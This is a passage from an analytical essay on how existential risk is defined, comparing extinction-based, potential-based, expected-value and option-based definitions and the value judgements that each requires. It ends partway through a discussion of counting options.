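# Value-laden definitions of existential risk and the politicisation of risk analysis

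## What existential risk means and what a definition does in risk analysis

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. The usual definitions all include human extinction but differ over what else counts. Several refer to humanity's "potential" or to a "desirable" future, and applying those terms requires some view of what is good. Critics argue that such wording brings the values of a few people into estimates that concern everyone. Defenders reply that a definition limited to extinction leaves out some of the worst things that could happen.

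A permanent world dictatorship that kills few people is the standard hard case. Suppose a single regime takes control of the planet with little bloodshed, and mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone starves. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a similar case in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* and ask when the existential catastrophe took place. If the term means only extinction, it took place when the volcano erupted. They find that answer unsatisfying because most of the damage was done once the regime was locked in. After that, some disaster was bound to kill everyone eventually.

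### The three questions of risk analysis

Risk analysts have a standard way of taking such a problem apart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce any risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a table. Each line has a scenario s, its probability p, and a number x that Kaplan and Garrick call the "consequence or evaluation measure", meaning the damage. The risk is the whole table:

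R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They reject the popular shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, because it would equate a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites their scheme for the practice of computing both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario.

A definition of existential catastrophe enters at the third question, because someone has to decide which consequences count as existential. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, the probability of an existential catastrophe is then the sum of pᵢ over every line of the table whose xᵢ meets the definition.

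In a hypothetical example, three analysts agree on the probabilities of three scenarios for the coming century: a pandemic that kills everyone (1%), a permanent dictatorship that kills few (2%), and a nuclear war that kills three billion people, after which the survivors rebuild (3%). They still report different levels of existential risk because they define it differently. The first counts only extinction and reports 1%. The second counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential and reports 3%. The third counts any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which excludes the dictatorship, and reports 4%.

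This limits Kaplan and Garrick's claim that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. The claim is plausible for probabilities but much less so for the choice of x, because an analyst cannot determine from evidence about surveillance or volcanoes whether to measure damage in deaths, property or lost futures. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, such as loss of life and loss of property. An analyst can therefore record deaths and loss of freedom separately without deciding how to weigh them, but has to choose weights to produce a single figure for "existential risk".

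### Where the term came from

People worried about human extinction long before they used the term "existential risk". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the worry through Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) to the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The fear in these works was mostly that everyone would die.

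The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the concept. In a note to the Foresight Institute, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited comments on a draft about "what I call 'existential risks'", which already included both extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (March 2002), sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the new term for risks that are global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death; Bostrom's example for an individual is a lifetime prison sentence, and a permanent world dictatorship is roughly the equivalent for a species.

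In this scheme, whether a risk is existential depends mainly on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom classes a stable and repressive world government as existential, but a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. His 2002 definition covers outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He added the word "desirable" to the definition itself when he restated it in 2013.

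*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, attributes the prominence of a related term, "global catastrophic risk", to a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The editors used the term loosely, for risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Later authors have tended to define it by a death toll, often 10% of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover.

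*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a long critique of the field, describes existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. This is true on the 2008 wording, but not if a global catastrophe must kill at least 10% of people. The dictatorship could then be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition without being a global catastrophe.

Jehn and colleagues counted about 10 documents on existential risk published in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. They excluded many papers that used the term in an unrelated sense, such as for a patient's illness. Within the field, researchers have used the term differently depending on their motives. Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research. The earliest grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. A later wave drew on longtermism and aimed to create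 as much value as possible over the long run. Researchers in the most recent wave study global systems and take comparatively little interest in ethics.

### Four kinds of definition

The definitions now in circulation fall into four kinds. The table gives one wording for each and applies it to the dictatorship.

| Kind | Wording | Where it comes from | Is the dictatorship an existential catastrophe? |
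|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based | "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" | Cotton-Barratt and Ord, quoting Bostrom's 2013 version | Yes, if it is truly permanent and excludes most of what is desirable |
| Expected-value | "the loss of a large fraction of expected value" | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Yes, from the takeover onwards, if most of the expected value goes with it |
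| Option-based | "the entire set of possible futures" | Cremer and Kemp, reporting how Ord understands "potential" | Yes, if nobody can undo it and it closes off most other futures |
| Mortality-based | "the end of existence of our descendants" | Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who call it the simple definition | No, not until something kills everyone |

The categories in these rows can overlap. Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is potential-based on its face. If "potential" means every future still open to humanity, the definition becomes option-based.

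A small change to the story makes the top two rows differ. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suppose that people under the regime have a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition then gives no clear answer. Denying that the takeover was an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because it is the kind of event people should try to prevent, but calling it one is odd if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition instead uses expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. Expected value can fall by degrees, so the takeover counts immediately, and a later loss of all hope would count as a second catastrophe. But somebody must supply both the probabilities and the values. By "value", Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

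### Evaluative and descriptive terms

"Desirable", "flourishing" and "value" are evaluative terms, used to call something good or bad. "Deaths" and "irreversible" are descriptive terms, and people with opposite ideals could in principle agree on whether they apply. A clinical definition is one that an analyst can apply by observing or counting outcomes, without first deciding what is good. The mortality-based and option-based definitions are the ones that might qualify as clinical.

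In 2002, Bostrom called one class of existential risk "shrieks". In a shriek, humanity's technologically enhanced successors come to exist, but they realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He puts the repressive world regime in this class, but concedes that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his example, a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today. Even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation would then be a major existential risk if it took eighty years, because almost everyone now living would have died first.

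Defining existential risk as extinction, as one US statute does, looks safer but still depends on an earlier value judgement. Bostrom notes that his category of sudden extinction assumes it is not worse to be alive than not. Philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists several grounds for doubt. The claim that extinction would be enormously bad follows easily if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less easily on some other theories. Some people give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Others think humans harm animals so much that an early end to humanity would be a net gain.

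People who hold these views could agree with everyone else on whether the last human had died, but disagree about whether that was a catastrophe. Greaves adds that they would probably still count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. In their view, the mortality-based definition is therefore wrong to include extinction and wrong to exclude the takeover.

A value judgement can enter when someone chooses a definition or when someone applies it. Here, a definition is "value-laden" if applying it requires a judgement about what is good or how much it matters. A definition based on the number of deaths is not value-laden in this sense, even though the decision to count deaths was a value judgement.

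Another distinction is between risk assessment, which means estimating what could happen and how likely it is, and risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. Kaplan and Garrick treat risk analysis as input to a decision that also involves costs and benefits, and they hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation. The third question, about consequences, can involve more than assessment. Estimating how many people a regime would kill is assessment, but judging that life under the regime would be about as bad as extinction is a value judgement, and it can enter the assessment without anyone saying so.

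The choice of definition affects decisions about surveillance. Cremer and Kemp read a later essay of Bostrom's as a case for ubiquitous surveillance and policing against existential threats, and they point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Under a potential-based definition, that danger is counted with the threats the system is meant to prevent, whereas under a mortality-based definition it is a side effect that the decision-maker has to remember to assess separately.

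### Value-laden, contested and politicised

People debating these definitions often conflate three claims: that a definition is value-laden, that it is contested, and that it politicises analysis. A definition is contested when informed people dispute its wording or what falls under it. It politicises analysis when it leads people to accept or reject findings by political allegiance, or leads somebody to shape the findings to serve a side. Critics who object that "desirable" is a value word need one premise to infer that people will dispute the definition and another to infer that the dispute will politicise the analysis, but they often make both inferences quickly.

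A value-laden definition need not be contested, because people with different values can reach the same verdict. A utilitarian would object to a permanent dictatorship because it prevents happiness, a liberal because it destroys freedom, and many religious believers because it forces people to act against their conscience. Bostrom similarly wrote that some scenarios would be shrieks on most reasonable readings of "desirable".

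Cremer and Kemp are right that only a minority of philosophers hold the philosophy behind Bostrom's approach. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. But people who reject a theory can still accept its conclusions, and the survey didn't measure how many people would mind living under a permanent tyranny. A better example from Cremer and Kemp is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's account also counts this as an existential catastrophe, and many people would probably disagree. The same evaluative word is therefore uncontroversial when applied to permanent tyranny but divisive when applied to this future.

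A contested definition does not have to politicise anything, either. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years. Its final report suggested that each author define the word in his own way and explain that definition clearly. The definition was heavily contested, but nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that the members split along party lines. The dispute over "existential risk" has mostly been of the same sort. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected to Bostrom's definition in the same year that Cotton-Barratt and Ord offered a replacement, and these were disagreements among specialists about how to draw a boundary.

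A dispute of this kind becomes political only if the opposing views line up with existing allegiances and the stakes lead people to judge a finding by whom it helps. Whether that happens is an empirical question about particular publics and institutions, which the wording of a definition cannot settle. Conflict can also arise when the definition is descriptive. Deaths from COVID-19 are about as easy to count as any outcome in risk analysis, yet Cremer and Kemp cite the pandemic as a crisis in which people clashed over what makes a good society.

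## Definitions based on humanity's potential, flourishing or expected value

Three definitions dominate the discussion of existential risks other than extinction. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. In 2020, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition includes any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Greaves regards Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent, because an extinct humanity has no potential left, so Ord did not need to mention extinction separately.

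To apply any of these definitions, an analyst must decide whose future counts, what would be good, how large and lasting the loss must be, and what to measure the loss against. The table shows which words in each definition bear on those decisions.

| Decision | Bostrom (2013) | Ord (2020) | Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose future counts? | "Earth-originating intelligent life" | "humanity", in a broad sense | Not stated |
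| What is good? | "desirable future development" | "potential" | "value" |
| How large a loss? | "drastic destruction" | "destruction" | "a large fraction" |
| How lasting? | "permanent" | Permanent, though only Ord's discussion makes this clear | No condition |
| Compared with what? | The best future humanity could reach, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord read him | Left open | What people could expect before the event |

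### Whose future counts

Ord does not restrict "humanity" to *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he concentrates on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If people ever create new kinds of moral agents, he thinks "humanity" should include them. Bostrom uses the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" for the same purpose. He does not think it would necessarily be a catastrophe if people evolved, or altered themselves, until they no longer belonged to our species.

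Applying such a definition requires deciding which successors to humanity would be acceptable. Greaves thinks artificial intelligence could replace humanity without catastrophe if it were intelligent and sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Even machines that feel nothing might be acceptable if they created large numbers of beings whose lives went well. Ord worries about the case in which they don't. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his list of dystopias that people might bring about on purpose, which includes a world where humanity has replaced itself with unfeeling machines. Two analysts could agree on the probability of such a replacement and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, because they disagree about which minds matter.

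Bostrom also suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, though people who want humanity to stay as it is would welcome that outcome. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the existing species, partly because researchers can ask living people what future they want.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not specify whose future they mean. Greaves adds "of the future of humanity" to exclude value that would exist whether or not humanity did, such as the pleasures of aliens who never meet us. Without her addition, human extinction might not qualify as an existential catastrophe if a large alien civilisation accounted for most of the value in the universe.

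### Technological maturity and the meaning of "desirable"

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives "desirable" more content by sorting existential catastrophes into four classes, which Cremer and Kemp summarise as follows:

1. Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing.
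3. Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irredeemably flawed.
4. Humanity reaches maturity but comes to ruin before it can realise its full potential.

Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilisation has about as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. Cremer and Kemp conclude that Bostrom equates a desirable future with reaching this stage. This slightly overstates his position. He treats maturity as necessary for a desirable future but not sufficient, since a civilisation in the third class is mature and still counts as a catastrophe. But their objection depends only on maturity being necessary. The second class includes any society that settles permanently at a technological level far below the maximum, however well its members live.

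The second class depends on the claim that every society that stops far short of the technological maximum has lost most of what was worth having. Someone who cares mainly about virtue, freedom or equality has no obvious reason to believe that. A defender could argue that control over nature helps with almost any goal, from curing disease to protecting wilderness. This is a good argument for wanting more technology than we have now, but it does not establish the much stronger claim.

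Ord's definition does not mention technology, but his examples have similar implications. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as saying that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, then merely locking in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at first, but may have lost most of what its life could have been.

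The comparison works because nearly everyone agrees that an uneducated child misses a great deal. People agree less about whether humanity would miss a great deal by staying as it is. Whether its potential "greatly exceeds" the present depends on what they think is worth achieving, so the "if" clause in Ord's sentence requires a value judgement.

### What flourishing could mean

None of the three definitions contains the word "flourishing", but Ord uses it in *The Precipice* to explain what is at stake. Early in the book, he looks ahead to hundreds of millions of years on Earth, enough time to create "heights of flourishing unimaginable today". He also allows that "some very minor types of flourishing" might survive an existential catastrophe, so an analyst who follows him has to distinguish minor flourishing from major.

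Philosophers usually group accounts of well-being into three families, and Cremer and Kemp note that a utilitarian could adopt any of them. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Objective-list theories list things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, typically including knowledge, friendship and autonomy.

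These accounts can lead to different judgements of one of Ord's own examples, a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion. Suppose the believers are happy and want no other life. A hedonist or a desire theorist would have to say they are doing well. An objective-list theorist who values autonomy and free inquiry would say they are not, unless the list also includes living by the true faith, in which case the believers may be doing better than anyone in history. A hedonist could still call the lock-in a catastrophe, but only by arguing that some other future would have contained much more happiness.

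A survey team measuring the believers' flourishing could record how happy they feel, how many of their wishes come true, or how freely they can change their minds. Each measure suits one account of flourishing and might be irrelevant on another, so the team would have to choose an account, or a way of combining several, before it could report a single score.

An account of flourishing also leaves out how many people there should be. Total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of well-being, count every additional happy life as a gain. Someone else might care how well people live in each generation but not whether there are ten billion of them or ten trillion. The two could agree about what makes a life good and still disagree about whether a small, contented civilisation has flourished.

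### How large and how lasting a loss

Ord writes that after an existential catastrophe, "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and he deliberately leaves the thresholds vague. Losing 60% of our potential would fit the first half of this description but not the second, because 40% is not very little. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes writing "the vast majority" into the definition, which would exclude the 60% loss. That loss would instead be a "non-existential trajectory change", which could still be important.

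Judging whether a loss is permanent is partly forecasting. Greaves points out that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know that it would last. If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy most of the future's value, they could only say that one had probably happened. The expected-value definition avoids this problem because the takeover immediately lowers the future's expected value. But this definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, and Greaves illustrates the consequences with a deliberately unrealistic case.

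Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all their lives and then dies. The victims have no descendants, and life returns to normal by 2200. If there are enough victims, the episode destroys as much expected value as human extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. Bostrom's definition excludes it, because humanity's potential afterwards is intact. Greaves thinks that someone drafting a definition could reasonably require the loss to be permanent, to keep attention on the dangers we actually face, none of which is like this. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering might reply that such torture is among the worst things a definition could leave out.

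Bostrom's word "premature" raises a similar question about time. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Ord explains what "early" means by comparing humanity to a young person with most of life still ahead. Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, describes the philosopher James Lenman's doubts about this comparison. A human life has a usual length and familiar stages, but a species does not, so we could be living in humanity's childhood or its old age, depending on whether it lasts another million years or ends tomorrow. Maheshwari also asks how anyone would establish that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't done so already.

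### What to compare the loss with

Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare the world after an event with what people could have expected before it. They read Bostrom as comparing that world with the most optimistic future that humanity could have reached. The choice of comparison matters most when the best future was always unlikely.

Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of a magnificent future worth 1,000 and will otherwise have a modest one worth 10, with extinction worth 0. The expected value is just under 11. If some event removes the 0.1% chance, the value of the best available future falls by 99%, from 1,000 to 10, but expected value falls by only 9%. The event is therefore an existential catastrophe when measured against the best possible future, but a moderate setback when measured against expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude more generally that, on Bostrom's baseline, merely failing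 to achieve something extremely good is a catastrophe.

Ord's word "potential" could refer to either baseline, and Greaves tests three ways of making it precise. One is the value of the best future that remains possible. She objects that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. Her more practical counterexample is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. On this reading, humanity's potential has not declined, because the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, yet nearly everyone would call the takeover a catastrophe.

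"Potential" can also be read as the value we could expect if humanity always took the best course open to it. This fails on the same case, because the dictators are part of humanity and the best course would include their resignation. The remaining candidate is ordinary expected value, and Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to it. Reading "potential" as the set of futures still open to humanity also requires a value judgement. Maheshwari observes that this set includes genocides and ages of misery, so an analyst would have to restrict it to good futures for its loss to look bad.

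### Greaves's formula

If potential amounts to expected value, one formula can cover all three definitions, apart from the condition of permanence. Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that is nearly as bad as humanity's immediate extinction, or worse. In slightly simplified notation, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

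Here V is the value of how the world turns out, E[V] is its expected value before the event, and E[V | C] is its expected value given that C happens. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is a fraction below 1. The left side is the loss in expected value from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from X. Greaves says α might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

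The formula uses only differences in value, so an analyst can put extinction at 0 and the present outlook at 100 without deciding where the line between good and bad outcomes falls. Suppose humanity settles permanently into a comfortable society with little technology, where people are healthy and live in peace but never leave Earth, and science stops. The number of points this future keeps out of 100 depends on the analyst's value profile, a stated set of weights for different kinds of outcome. The profiles and scores below are invented for illustration.

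| Value profile | Score of the society | Loss | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | Catastrophe at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the total number of good lives and the growth of knowledge | 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Counts how well people live in each generation | 90 | 10 | No | No |
| Gives weight to both | 30 | 70 | Yes | No |

The analysts in the top two rows agree about every fact but disagree about whether the society is an existential catastrophe, and raising α from 50% to 90% does not resolve their disagreement. The change affects the verdict only for profiles that give the society between 10 and 50 points. A committee could therefore settle the bottom row by agreeing on what "a large fraction" means, but the analysts in the top two rows would still disagree.

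Some writers on the subject would consider a score of 5 generous. Cremer and Kemp report one low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live if humanity stays on Earth, and Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that had colonised our supercluster of galaxies could run 10³⁸ simulated conscious beings per century. If the present outlook includes a one-in-a-billion chance of a single such century, the expected number of lives is about 10²⁹, or ten trillion times the Earthbound figure. An analyst who adds up lives and values each one equally would therefore give the low-technology society about a hundred-billionth of a point. By this scoring, almost any future confined to Earth is a catastrophe, whatever the lives in it are like.

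The benchmark itself contains a value judgement, because the formula works only if extinction would be very bad. An analyst who thinks humanity does more harm than good might value the present outlook at −10 and extinction at 0. The bracket on the right is then −10, and with α at 50% the threshold is −5. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is more than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that people with such views need another benchmark. If their doubts come from what humans do to animals, she suggests measuring catastrophes by the intrinsic value of the human lives lost.

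The formula also needs probabilities, which raise a problem unrelated to ethics. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. To put numbers on her case, suppose the public believes there is an 80% chance of overthrowing the regime. If freedom is worth 100 and permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the expected value is 80. When proof that the regime is permanent leaks out, the expected value falls to 0, so the leak counts as an existential catastrophe under the formula. That seems wrong, because the leak only revealed a disaster that had already happened.

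Greaves therefore prefers a version of the formula that counts only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging. The leak did not cause the lock-in, so on this version expected value stays at 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord can solve the problem differently, because they had objective probabilities in mind. The regime's objective chance of falling was close to zero from the day it locked itself in, whatever the public believed. But it is hard to say what makes such a chance objective. If the laws of physics are deterministic, every future event already has a probability of 0 or 1. Greaves suggests using the kind of chances that historians and political scientists use, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in all-out nuclear war. An analyst would still have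 to choose which science to take the chances from.

### Vague terms and hidden values

Cremer and Kemp argue that the definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous or replicable risk assessment. They ask how severe the "destruction" must be and how likely it must be to be permanent. They also ask how probable an event must be to count as an existential risk, and whether analysts should take dangers seriously when the evidence for them is a thought experiment. They say that whether a classification looks reasonable depends on whether the reader shares the author's assumptions.

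The objection is fair to the definitions as published, but it treats problems of different difficulty as if they were alike. An analyst can specify how large the loss must be by stating a value for α, much as engineers state a safety margin, and can do the same for the required probability of permanence. Greaves accepts a vague α because she thinks the concept is vague in the same way. That is reasonable in a philosophical survey, but much less so in a risk assessment that someone else is meant to check. V is the harder problem because none of the three definitions supplies a value profile. A second team could reproduce the first team's result if it had the same profile, but two careful teams could choose profiles as different as those in the top two rows of the table.

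Cremer and Kemp also argue that neutral wording can hide values that still have influence. They think Bostrom's older approach is at least open, because readers can see his commitment to transforming humanity and discount for it. Ord's definition looks neutral, but they find the same commitments in the rest of his book, whose last chapter dwells on expansion into space. This alone proves little, because an author can describe the future he hopes for without building it into his definition.

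Their evidence about the collapse of civilisation is stronger. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and describes collapse as "a world without civilization". Cremer and Kemp take this to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, and they object that Ord does not explain why farming, cities or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. He classes a whole way of life as a catastrophe before anyone has agreed what our potential is. His remark about "very minor types of flourishing" also refers to this case, and assumes that people without civilisation could flourish only a little. Many readers will agree with him, but this is a judgement about what makes life good, and it is not apparent from the phrase "longterm potential".

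Cremer and Kemp make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, which Ord considers the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years. He recommends research on making advanced systems safe instead of delaying or stopping their development, and they suspect that he either thinks the technology is inevitable or wants its potential benefits. The inference is weaker here, because someone who did not want the technology might recommend the same research if a worldwide halt looked unachievable.

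Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls "existential security", and only then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. They argue that if an existential risk is a threat to our potential, we can't identify the risks, or know that we have reached security, until we have worked out what that potential is.

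*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as "making a deliberate choice not to define" how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He gives part of his reason for thinking that the definition can still work in a talk that Edge published as *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*. He says that humanity's potential is vast however one thinks about achievement, whether as well-being in each life, knowledge, great art or just societies. Almost all of it should lie in the future, because the future could be so long. If that is right, an event that ends the future destroys most of what matters on each of these views, and we can call it a catastrophe without choosing between them.

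This reply works well for extinction, and probably for permanent tyranny too. Cremer and Kemp partly concede the point, since they accept that almost nobody would want to live in some futures and that an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good options at once. A definition can identify such cases without a complete theory of value, just as parents can see that an accident has harmed their child's prospects before they know what the child will want to do in life.

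But Ord's argument is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that achievements add up over time, so that a billion years of just societies are worth far more than a thousand. Someone who thinks it matters only whether humanity ever becomes just, not for how long or on how many planets, would not find most of the value in the distant future. When people's value profiles give opposite results, as with the low-technology society, a definition that leaves the content open does not tell an analyst whether to count the outcome as an existential catastrophe.

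These disagreements affect decisions that must be made before any Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp give the example of slowing technological progress. Transhumanists, who see humanity's potential in overcoming its biological limits, consider slowing down a risk, while other people see the risk in speeding up. A government that has to set the pace of research now will favour one of these views over the other, even if its definition of existential risk mentions neither.

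## Definitions based on the loss of future options

A government that does not want to choose between transhumanists and people who want humanity to stay as it is could try to keep both futures available. Each side loses if an irreversible decision goes the other way, so both might agree not to decide yet. Option-based definitions build on this shared interest by defining the catastrophe as the irreversible loss of possible futures, so nobody has to say which future would be best.

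Irreversibility also helps explain why people alive now should act. In a 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Ord asked why later generations, who will probably be richer and more capable, couldn't look after themselves. He answered that nobody can repair an irrevocable loss, however capable they are.

### Potential as a set of futures

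In the same interview, Ord described humanity's potential as the "set of all possible futures that we could instantiate", which includes everything people might do together across all time. Extinction reduces the set to a single future, because humans then make no more choices. An unrecoverable collapse leaves a few meagre options, and a permanent dystopia confines humanity to a bad part of the set.

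Moments later he gave a different account, on which our potential is "the value of the best realistically realizable worlds available to us". An event that removed half of humanity's possible futures but left the best ones would reduce our potential on the first account but not on the second. Only the first account could support a clinical definition, because applying the second requires deciding which worlds are best.

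According to a comment under the online post in which Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their 2015 paper, the researcher Daniel Dewey suggested defining existential risk without evaluative words, as a reduction in the number of options available. The commenter doubted that this could work. He thought an objective count of options would turn into a count of physical quantities that nobody cares about, such as how many particles people control and how many ways they can arrange them.

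### The Long Reflection

The most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is Ord's Long Reflection, in which humanity would postpone any attempt to achieve its potential until it had finished discussing its possible futures. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his description of people "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, collects suggestions about how long this might take. They range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the "thousands or millions of years" that Wei Dai proposed in a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. The philosopher William MacAskill has tentatively suggested a million years.

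A pause of that length requires extremely low risk. *What is existential security* points out that even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough period. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding one for 10,000 years.

The EA Forum entry also describes a criticism, which it traces to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, that reducing the risk that far would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and cognitive enhancement, which people were supposed to postpone until the Long Reflection. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) quotes a sympathetic description from the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in which people reflect, perhaps with "improved cognitive ability", before deciding whether to spread to the stars. If the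 improvement came from enhancement, they would already have made one of the contested choices.

This is a serious problem for a plan with two separate stages, but less so for the modest advice to postpone whatever can safely wait. Even that advice involves trade-offs between dangers. A world government strong enough to stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon would make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely. An option-based definition counts both as existential risks, but gives no guidance on how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

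Keeping a question open for humanity can prevent individuals from deciding it for themselves. Ord told his interviewer that later generations should decide whether humans change their own biology, and he hoped they would do so deliberately instead of "letting people do whatever they want". A transhumanist who expects to die before they decide could reasonably object that someone else is preserving humanity's options by taking away hers.

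### What flexibility is worth

Economists have a precise account of why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. "Option value" is a broad term for the value of keeping a choice available. "Quasi-option value" is the part that comes from being able to learn more before choosing. Economists usually credit the idea of quasi-option value to 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, independently, by Claude Henry.

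Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley and bring benefits worth 60. If the valley survives, it will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, depending on whether a rare plant there yields a medicine. Someone who has to decide today compares 60 with an average of 50 and builds the dam. Someone who can wait for botanists to study the plant will keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth 0. The expected result of waiting is

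½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80

The flexibility is therefore worth 80 − 60 = 20, and waiting makes sense as long as it costs less than that.

A neighbour who would value the valley at only 40 even if the plant proved useful would build the dam whatever the botanists found, so flexibility is worth nothing to her. More generally, let V be the value a person puts on the valley if the plant proves useful. Flexibility is then worth nothing when V is below 60, (V − 60)/2 when V is between 60 and 120, and 30 when V is above 120. The formula contains no moral theory, but nobody can use it without supplying a value for V.

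The neighbour may even have a reason to destroy the option. Suppose the people who decide later will value the valley at 100 if the plant is useful. In that case they will keep it, and she will get 40 instead of the 60 the dam would have given her. Her expected result from waiting is ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50, which is 10 less than she would get if the dam were built now.

The argument that everyone should want humanity's options kept open applies only to people who think they could learn something that would change their minds and who are willing to trust whoever decides later. A believer who is certain of her faith and expects her descendants to abandon it meets neither condition, so by her own values she would do better to lock the faith in while she can.

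### Counting options

To say that an event has destroyed most of humanity's options, an analyst needs some way of measuring a set of options. The obvious measure is their number. A theorem that economists usually credit to Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) shows how hard it is to avoid this measure once we ignore how good the options are. It concerns rankings of finite sets by the freedom of choice they offer, and it starts from three requirements:

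1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

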